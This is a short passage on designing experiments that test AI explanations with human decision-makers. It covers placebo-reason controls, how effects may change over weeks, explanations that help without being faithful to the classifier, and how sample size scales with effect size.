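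The effects of form and content may also not simply add together. Over several weeks, officers would probably notice that the empty reasons never changed and stop reading them, while real reasons might hold their attention. The 6 extra decisions could then disappear in the group given empty reasons but remain in the group given real ones, and a one-hour experiment would be too short to show this.

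An explanation can do better than the control without being faithful to the model. Reasons written by a language model that never saw how the classifier worked could still help people decide, because they may point to something real in the picture. An explanation that does poorly may still contain useful information that officers overlooked.

The control also requires more participants. The number needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. If real highlights beat no highlights by 10 points but beat random highlights by only 3, the second comparison needs about 11 times as many participants as the first.
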